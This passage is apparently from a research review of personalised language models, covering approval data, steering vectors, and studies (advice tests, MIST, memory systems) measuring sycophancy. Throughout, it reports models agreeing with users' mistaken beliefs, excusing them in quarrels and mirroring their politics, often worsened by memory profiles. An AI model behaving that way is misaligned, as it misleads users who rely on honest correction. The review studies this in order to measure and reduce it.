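| Basis for the proposed actions | Share ticked |
|---|---|
| The user's past decisions | 85.7% |
| The request alone | 81.7% |
| Rules the user had written about their ideal assistant | 74.1% |
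| Research papers the user had picked to reflect their interests | 68.2% |

This is the best evidence so far that approval data can improve what a model writes for real people. But the advantage over using no history is 4.0 points, on the edge of statistical significance. The two other kinds of personal information made the proposals less popular than generic ones. Judging from users' comments on earlier proposals, the model seems to have brought in the user's own research where it didn't belong. Using past decisions avoided this, perhaps because they came from the same task the model was about to do. These decisions included rejected actions as well as accepted ones, so the gain can't be credited to approval alone.

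Approval also goes out of date, because it reflects what the user wanted for a particular purpose at the time. When 18 users went through four of their old requests again five months later, their new choices predicted their old ones with an F1 of only 0.672, and GPT-5 scored 0.664 on the same requests. One user had originally wanted a definition of fall detection for an audience, but now rejected it because they already knew what a fall was.

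### Whose approval?

A user's approval could help only because it identifies good replies, in which case other people's approval would help nearly as much. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with finished replies and real users. In 2023, 1,500 people had rated replies from various chatbots. Two years later, 530 of them returned and held blind conversations with four versions of Llama, which they scored from 0 to 100. The first was the standard Llama-3.1-8B. The second was fine-tuned on everyone's ratings together, and the third on the same ratings with an extra component that adapted to the individual. The fourth had a description of the user in its prompt.

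Fine-tuning on pooled ratings raised the score by 4.33 points out of 100 over the standard model, and the individual version raised it by 5.78. Pooled ratings therefore gave about 75% of the benefit, and distinguishing whose ratings they were added 1.46 points. That addition was statistically significant on the rating scale but not in the users' final rankings. The pooled ratings included each user's own, so the comparison is less clean than if other people's ratings had replaced them. The ratings also changed the model's weights, so the result may not apply to likes and dislikes in a prompt. The fine-tuned models also wrote longer and more flattering replies, and people favored both length and flattery.

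The version with a description in its prompt scored 3.61 points below the standard model. Its replies were shorter, and after correcting for length the researchers no longer found a significant penalty in users' choices and rankings. Descriptions that gave only demographic facts led to an average score of 52, while those that added a summary of the person's stated preferences, past conversations and ratings led to 59. Some of that extra information evidently helped, but the summary combines approval with other information, so the effect of approval can't be isolated. Even with the summary, the prompt did not beat fine-tuning.

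Kirk and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. On average, the simulated users ranked the four models much as the real ones had, but they were poor stand-ins for individuals. Given the transcripts of a person's conversations, GPT-4o picked that person's favourite model 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The person's own ratings agreed with their ranking 68.8% of the time. This is a reason for some caution about personalisation studies that rely on simulated users, especially when they compare one user with another.

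One of these, *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026), created 40 simulated users from public LinkedIn profiles and had each hold 60 conversations with Qwen3-8B and with Qwen3-32B. The users never gave a like or a dislike, but they asked for changes, such as a shorter answer or more detailed reasoning. For each conversation, the researchers subtracted the model's internal activity during its first reply from its activity during a later, revised one. They averaged these differences into one vector per user and added it to the model's activity when it answered new questions. This vector resembles the style vector described earlier, but it captures how the user wants the assistant to change its replies rather than how the user writes.

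An AI judge that had the user's profile preferred the adjusted answers. With the smaller model, the best setting had an Elo rating of 1605, compared with 1364 without the vector. That gap corresponds to winning about 80% of direct comparisons.

Two controls test whether it matters whose vector is used and whether the user approved of the replies. In the first, the researchers tried other users' vectors on five of the users. The user's own vector beat the others by 32 to 105 points, depending on the model and settings, which corresponds to winning 55% to 65% of comparisons. These leads are much smaller than the 241-point gain over the unadjusted model, so much of that gain may come from changes that nearly any user would have asked for. With only five users, all simulated, the estimate is rough.

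The second control compares "positive" steering, which adds the vector, with "negative" steering, which subtracts it and so pushes the model away from everything the user had asked for. Positive steering won by about 240 points with the smaller model and 282 with the larger, which confirms that the vector points in a useful direction. Despite the names, the control does not compare liked replies with disliked ones, so it doesn't show whether approval matters. A test of approval could compare a vector built from revisions the user accepted with one built from revisions the user sent back.

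## Does personal history make a model more likely to agree with the user?

A personalised model should adapt to its user, but it can also adapt where it shouldn't. Sycophancy means agreeing with users or flattering them when the situation calls for something else, such as a correction. An assistant can usefully phrase the columnist's headline as a question because she likes questions, but it is sycophantic if it confirms a wrong passenger figure in her article because she believes it. LaMP can't detect sycophancy because it gives a high score to any output that matches what the user did.

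*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy is an overly affirmative or flattering answer. Perspective sycophancy is an answer that mirrors the user's viewpoint too closely, for instance by explaining tax policy to a conservative in conservative terms without saying the user is right. Both definitions depend on what counts as "excessive", which is hard to measure.

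### Asking "Was I wrong?"

For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini in place of their usual one. They sent 90 messages each on average, and the average conversation came to about 34,000 tokens. Jain and colleagues then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts, either with no context or with one of three kinds:

- the student's own conversations
- a memory profile of up to 20 sentences, extracted from those conversations by a prompted model
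- synthetic conversations of the same length, taken from a public collection of ChatGPT-generated exchanges and containing nothing about the student

The ten conflicts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers decide who was at fault. Readers had blamed the poster in every case. One poster had left a friend stuck in an airport for 17 hours and gone to sleep in a hotel. GPT-4o classified a model's answer as sycophantic if it contained no hint that the person asking had done something wrong. These classifications matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

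| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with own conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The largest increases occurred with memory profiles, although these were far shorter than the conversations they came from. But the prompt with the profile also included an instruction to base the answer on the user's personality traits, and the prompt with raw conversations did not. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the information about the user. They did not test the instruction with an empty profile or another student's profile, so it is unclear how much of the 45-point increase came from the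 instruction and how much from the information.

The estimates are also less precise than they look. The regression behind them has separate terms for men, for liberals and for liberal men, so the published changes describe only the eight students, out of 38, who are neither men nor liberals. The differences between groups were not significant, but with groups this small, the study could have missed sizeable ones.

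Some of the increase has nothing to do with the user. The synthetic conversations raised sycophancy by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama, compared with 4, 12 and 25 for the students' real conversations. Only about 3 of Gemini's 12 points therefore depended on the conversations being real. The Llama figures are less reliable, because the researchers excluded the 55% of synthetic contexts and 38% of real ones with which the model produced gibberish.

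Some of these answers may not have been mistakes. Reddit's readers judged the original posts, but the models saw ChatGPT rewrites of at most 100 words, which left out many details and turned romantic partners into friends. In one rewritten conflict, a person asked a friend to wear a hairnet after repeatedly finding hair in the food. A model that answers that this person did nothing wrong may be right. The conflicts were the same each time, so the increases still show that context changed the advice, but not that the advice got worse in every case.

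### Mirroring political views

To measure perspective sycophancy, Jain and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explain a policy the US government could adopt on topics such as immigration, abortion and taxes. The students compared an explanation written with their own conversations in the prompt with one written without them, and rated from 1 to 4 how well each matched their political views.

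Adding the conversations made no significant difference on average (+0.18 for Claude and −0.04 for GPT-4.1 Mini), but it did matter when the model could work out the student's politics. The researchers had each model guess the student's views, and the student rated the guess. When the student rated the guess "very accurate", the match was about 0.40 points closer for Claude and 0.24 points closer for GPT-4.1 Mini than when the model declined to guess.

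This is better evidence of a personal effect than the advice test, because the mirroring depended on what the conversations revealed. However, nobody assigned students at random to reveal their politics, and those who did may differ in other ways. The ratings also can't show when mirroring becomes excessive, because a policy explanation that suits a student's views may still be accurate.

### Trying another person's profile

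*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) included a version with somebody else's profile, which the advice test lacked. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree when talking to a particular invented person, and sent them to 14 models. They also labelled whether each claim was false, contested or impossible to verify, so that the grader could count only agreement with claims that called for some pushback.

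| Text placed before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Profile of the person the message was written for | +6.97 |
| That profile, then a long conversation with the same person | +3.53 |
| That profile, then a long run of maths, science and coding questions | +2.42 |
| Conversations with an invented person, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Profile of a different person | Little change |
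| Maths, science and coding questions only | −1.45 |

The user's own profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A different person's profile had little effect, which suggests that the profile's content matters, not just its presence. But as with the random swaps on LaMP, the other person's profile was probably about unrelated subjects. A profile of someone else with the same job and similar beliefs might have raised agreement nearly as much.

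Unrelated text slightly reduced agreement here, but increased it for three of the models in the advice test. The kind of text may explain the difference, since a long run of technical questions might encourage precise answers, and the synthetic conversations in the advice test also included writing tasks. This study also measured agreement with false or doubtful claims, while the advice test used quarrels between friends. So the effect of unrelated text seems to depend on the model, the kind of text and the task.

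Models also agree too readily when they have no user history. In *PersistBench* (2026), five models still failed about 30% of the sycophancy tests after the researchers removed the user's memories from the prompt. Some of these failures may be false alarms, because the judge could still see the memories and may have mistaken a coincidence for agreement.

### When a memory system stores a mistake

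In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a user's mistaken belief in one conversation affects a model's answer to a later question. Their benchmark, MIST, has 398 science and medical questions and 200 moral dilemmas. For each one, language models wrote a short conversation in which a user insists on a misconception and an assistant politely corrects it. The tested model then answered the question with either the whole conversation in its prompt or what one of three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS and Zep) had extracted from the conversation.

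The measure counts only answers that the model got right without any context:

sycophancy rate = P(the model picks the user's wrong option | it was right with no context)

On the moral dilemmas, the rates were:

| Model | Whole conversation | Zep | MemOS | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 17.1% | 34.6% | 41.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 15.9% | 22.3% | 40.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 21.0% | 47.9% | 55.3% |
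| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 31.8% | 61.1% | 69.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 17.3% | 30.6% | 46.7% |

The effect was much smaller on the science questions. Rates ranged from 1.5% to 5.7% with the whole conversation and from 2.8% to 14.4% with a memory system. In one of the 15 combinations of model and system, the rate fell slightly.

Bensal and colleagues mainly blame extraction, which tends to keep what the user said and drop the assistant's correction. Mem0 stored only about 47 tokens per moral dilemma. With GPT-5.2, Mem0's rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or firmly challenged it (42.1%), and it fell to 6.9% only when the user admitted the mistake. Losing the assistant's old replies did harm here because they contained the correction, although old replies can also carry errors forward.

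Lost corrections can't be the whole explanation, though. When the assistant had agreed with the user throughout, there was no correction to lose, and the whole conversation still produced a rate of only 15.5%, about a third of Mem0's. Another experiment varied the content and the surrounding prompt separately, again on the moral dilemmas:

| Content | Presented as memories | Minimal prompt |
|---|---|---|
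| Extracted memories | 31.2% | 27.7% |
| Original conversation | 21.4% | 12.6% |

Replacing the conversation with extracted memories raised the rate by 10 to 15 points. Presenting the same conversation as "memories" raised it by about 9 points. A model may treat a list of memories as something to act on, much as the models in the advice test may have followed the instruction to personalise.

None of these tests shows that the model was deferring to the user in particular. Correct stored beliefs often moved GPT-5.2 from a wrong answer to the right one, so the model may give weight to any relevant claim in its prompt. Storing the same misconception as a stranger's opinion would test this. If the model adopted it just as often, the problem would be misinformation in the prompt. Only the extra times it adopted the misconception when it was stored as the user's belief would be sycophancy towards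 the user.

Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0:

| Version | Sycophancy, moral | Sycophancy, science | Accuracy on a separate memory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Mem0 | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may be opinions or mistakes | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| Assistant's replies also passed to extraction | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| Prose summary of both sides instead of extraction | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

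Summaries worked best, and they were about as short as the extracted memories, so the improvement didn't come from giving the model more text. Neither of the better methods is ready for use. To get Mem0 to process the assistant's replies, the researchers labelled them as the user's, and the system often recorded the mistake and its correction as one confused belief. The summaries have no way to resolve contradictions as a history grows.

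### Five days of relationship advice

A model that agrees too readily does more harm if people trust it more because it seems to know them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to personalised advice. It randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots, and 992 people completed five daily conversations of 15 to 20 minutes about their relationships. One chatbot received a running summary of the person's earlier conversations. Another received a description based on a long questionnaire about the person's personality, values, politics, hobbies and life events. The control received neither.

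Participants noticed the personalisation, rating both personalised chatbots as knowing them better than the control did. But it made little difference to the main outcomes. Participants felt closer to the chatbot with each session, at the same rate in all three groups. Personalisation did not significantly change how much they said they disclosed, how much they regretted sharing, how comfortable they were asking a chatbot for advice or how many impossible suggestions they accepted from it in a final task. After correction for multiple testing, only one planned comparison showed a significant difference. The questionnaire group ended up more comfortable asking human experts for advice than the control group did.

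Exploratory analyses also found that people whose chatbot had conversation summaries accepted somewhat more of its plausible suggestions, and the amount of personal information in their messages rose faster. The same analyses found that both personalised groups were less willing to take the chatbot's advice after the first session, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. At that point the summary group's chatbot had no summary to use, only instructions on how to personalise, so the wording of the prompt may have put people off.

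The study lasted only five days, and it was designed to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones. It also didn't measure how often the chatbots agreed with people, so its null results don't conflict with the increases in sycophancy found elsewhere. The results suggest that, over a week, a chatbot that knows more about its users doesn't automatically gain much more influence over them.

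### When the user wants agreement

Personalisation is meant to produce some mirroring. Jain and colleagues point out that removing all of it could remove the empathy and adaptation that users value, and that sharing a user's perspective may help with personal advice but not with politics. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) adds that the same polite or sympathetic reply can be good communication in one setting and sycophancy in another. Someone has to decide where the boundary lies before better detection can settle such cases.

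People's choices between replies suggest they only sometimes want agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared the preferred and rejected replies in three public datasets. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote on replies to their own messages, the preferred reply was more validating in 28.4% of pairs and less validating in 19.8%, with the rest tied. This gap of 8.6 points grew to 23.4 when the user had made an invalid moral claim. In Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries, the corresponding gap was −2.3 points, meaning annotators preferred the less validating reply slightly more often.

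The easiest way to draw the line is to ask whether the right answer depends on who is asking. It does for the columnist's best headline, but not for which base pairs with adenine in DNA. The answers to MIST's science questions don't depend on the user, so any switch to the user's wrong answer is an error. Its moral dilemmas are less clear-cut, even though they come from stories with a strong consensus about the right action, because a model that has just read a user's moral views may take the question to be about what the user should do by their own standards. The warning that reduced Mem0's rate from 41.0% to 26.5% also told the model to answer as a neutral observer, so part of the original rate may have come from this ambiguity. For such questions, *OP-Bench* (2026) instead checks whether the model takes the user's side regardless of the circumstances.

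*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes both tasks where the model should use its memories, such as recommendations, and tasks where it should disregard them, because a model that ignored its user completely would get full marks on a test of only the second kind. Telling DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only where appropriate raised its accuracy by 31.6 points on questions where the user's preference conflicted with the evidence and the prompt contained the full conversation. The same instruction lowered accuracy by 13 to 21 points on tasks that called for personalisation.
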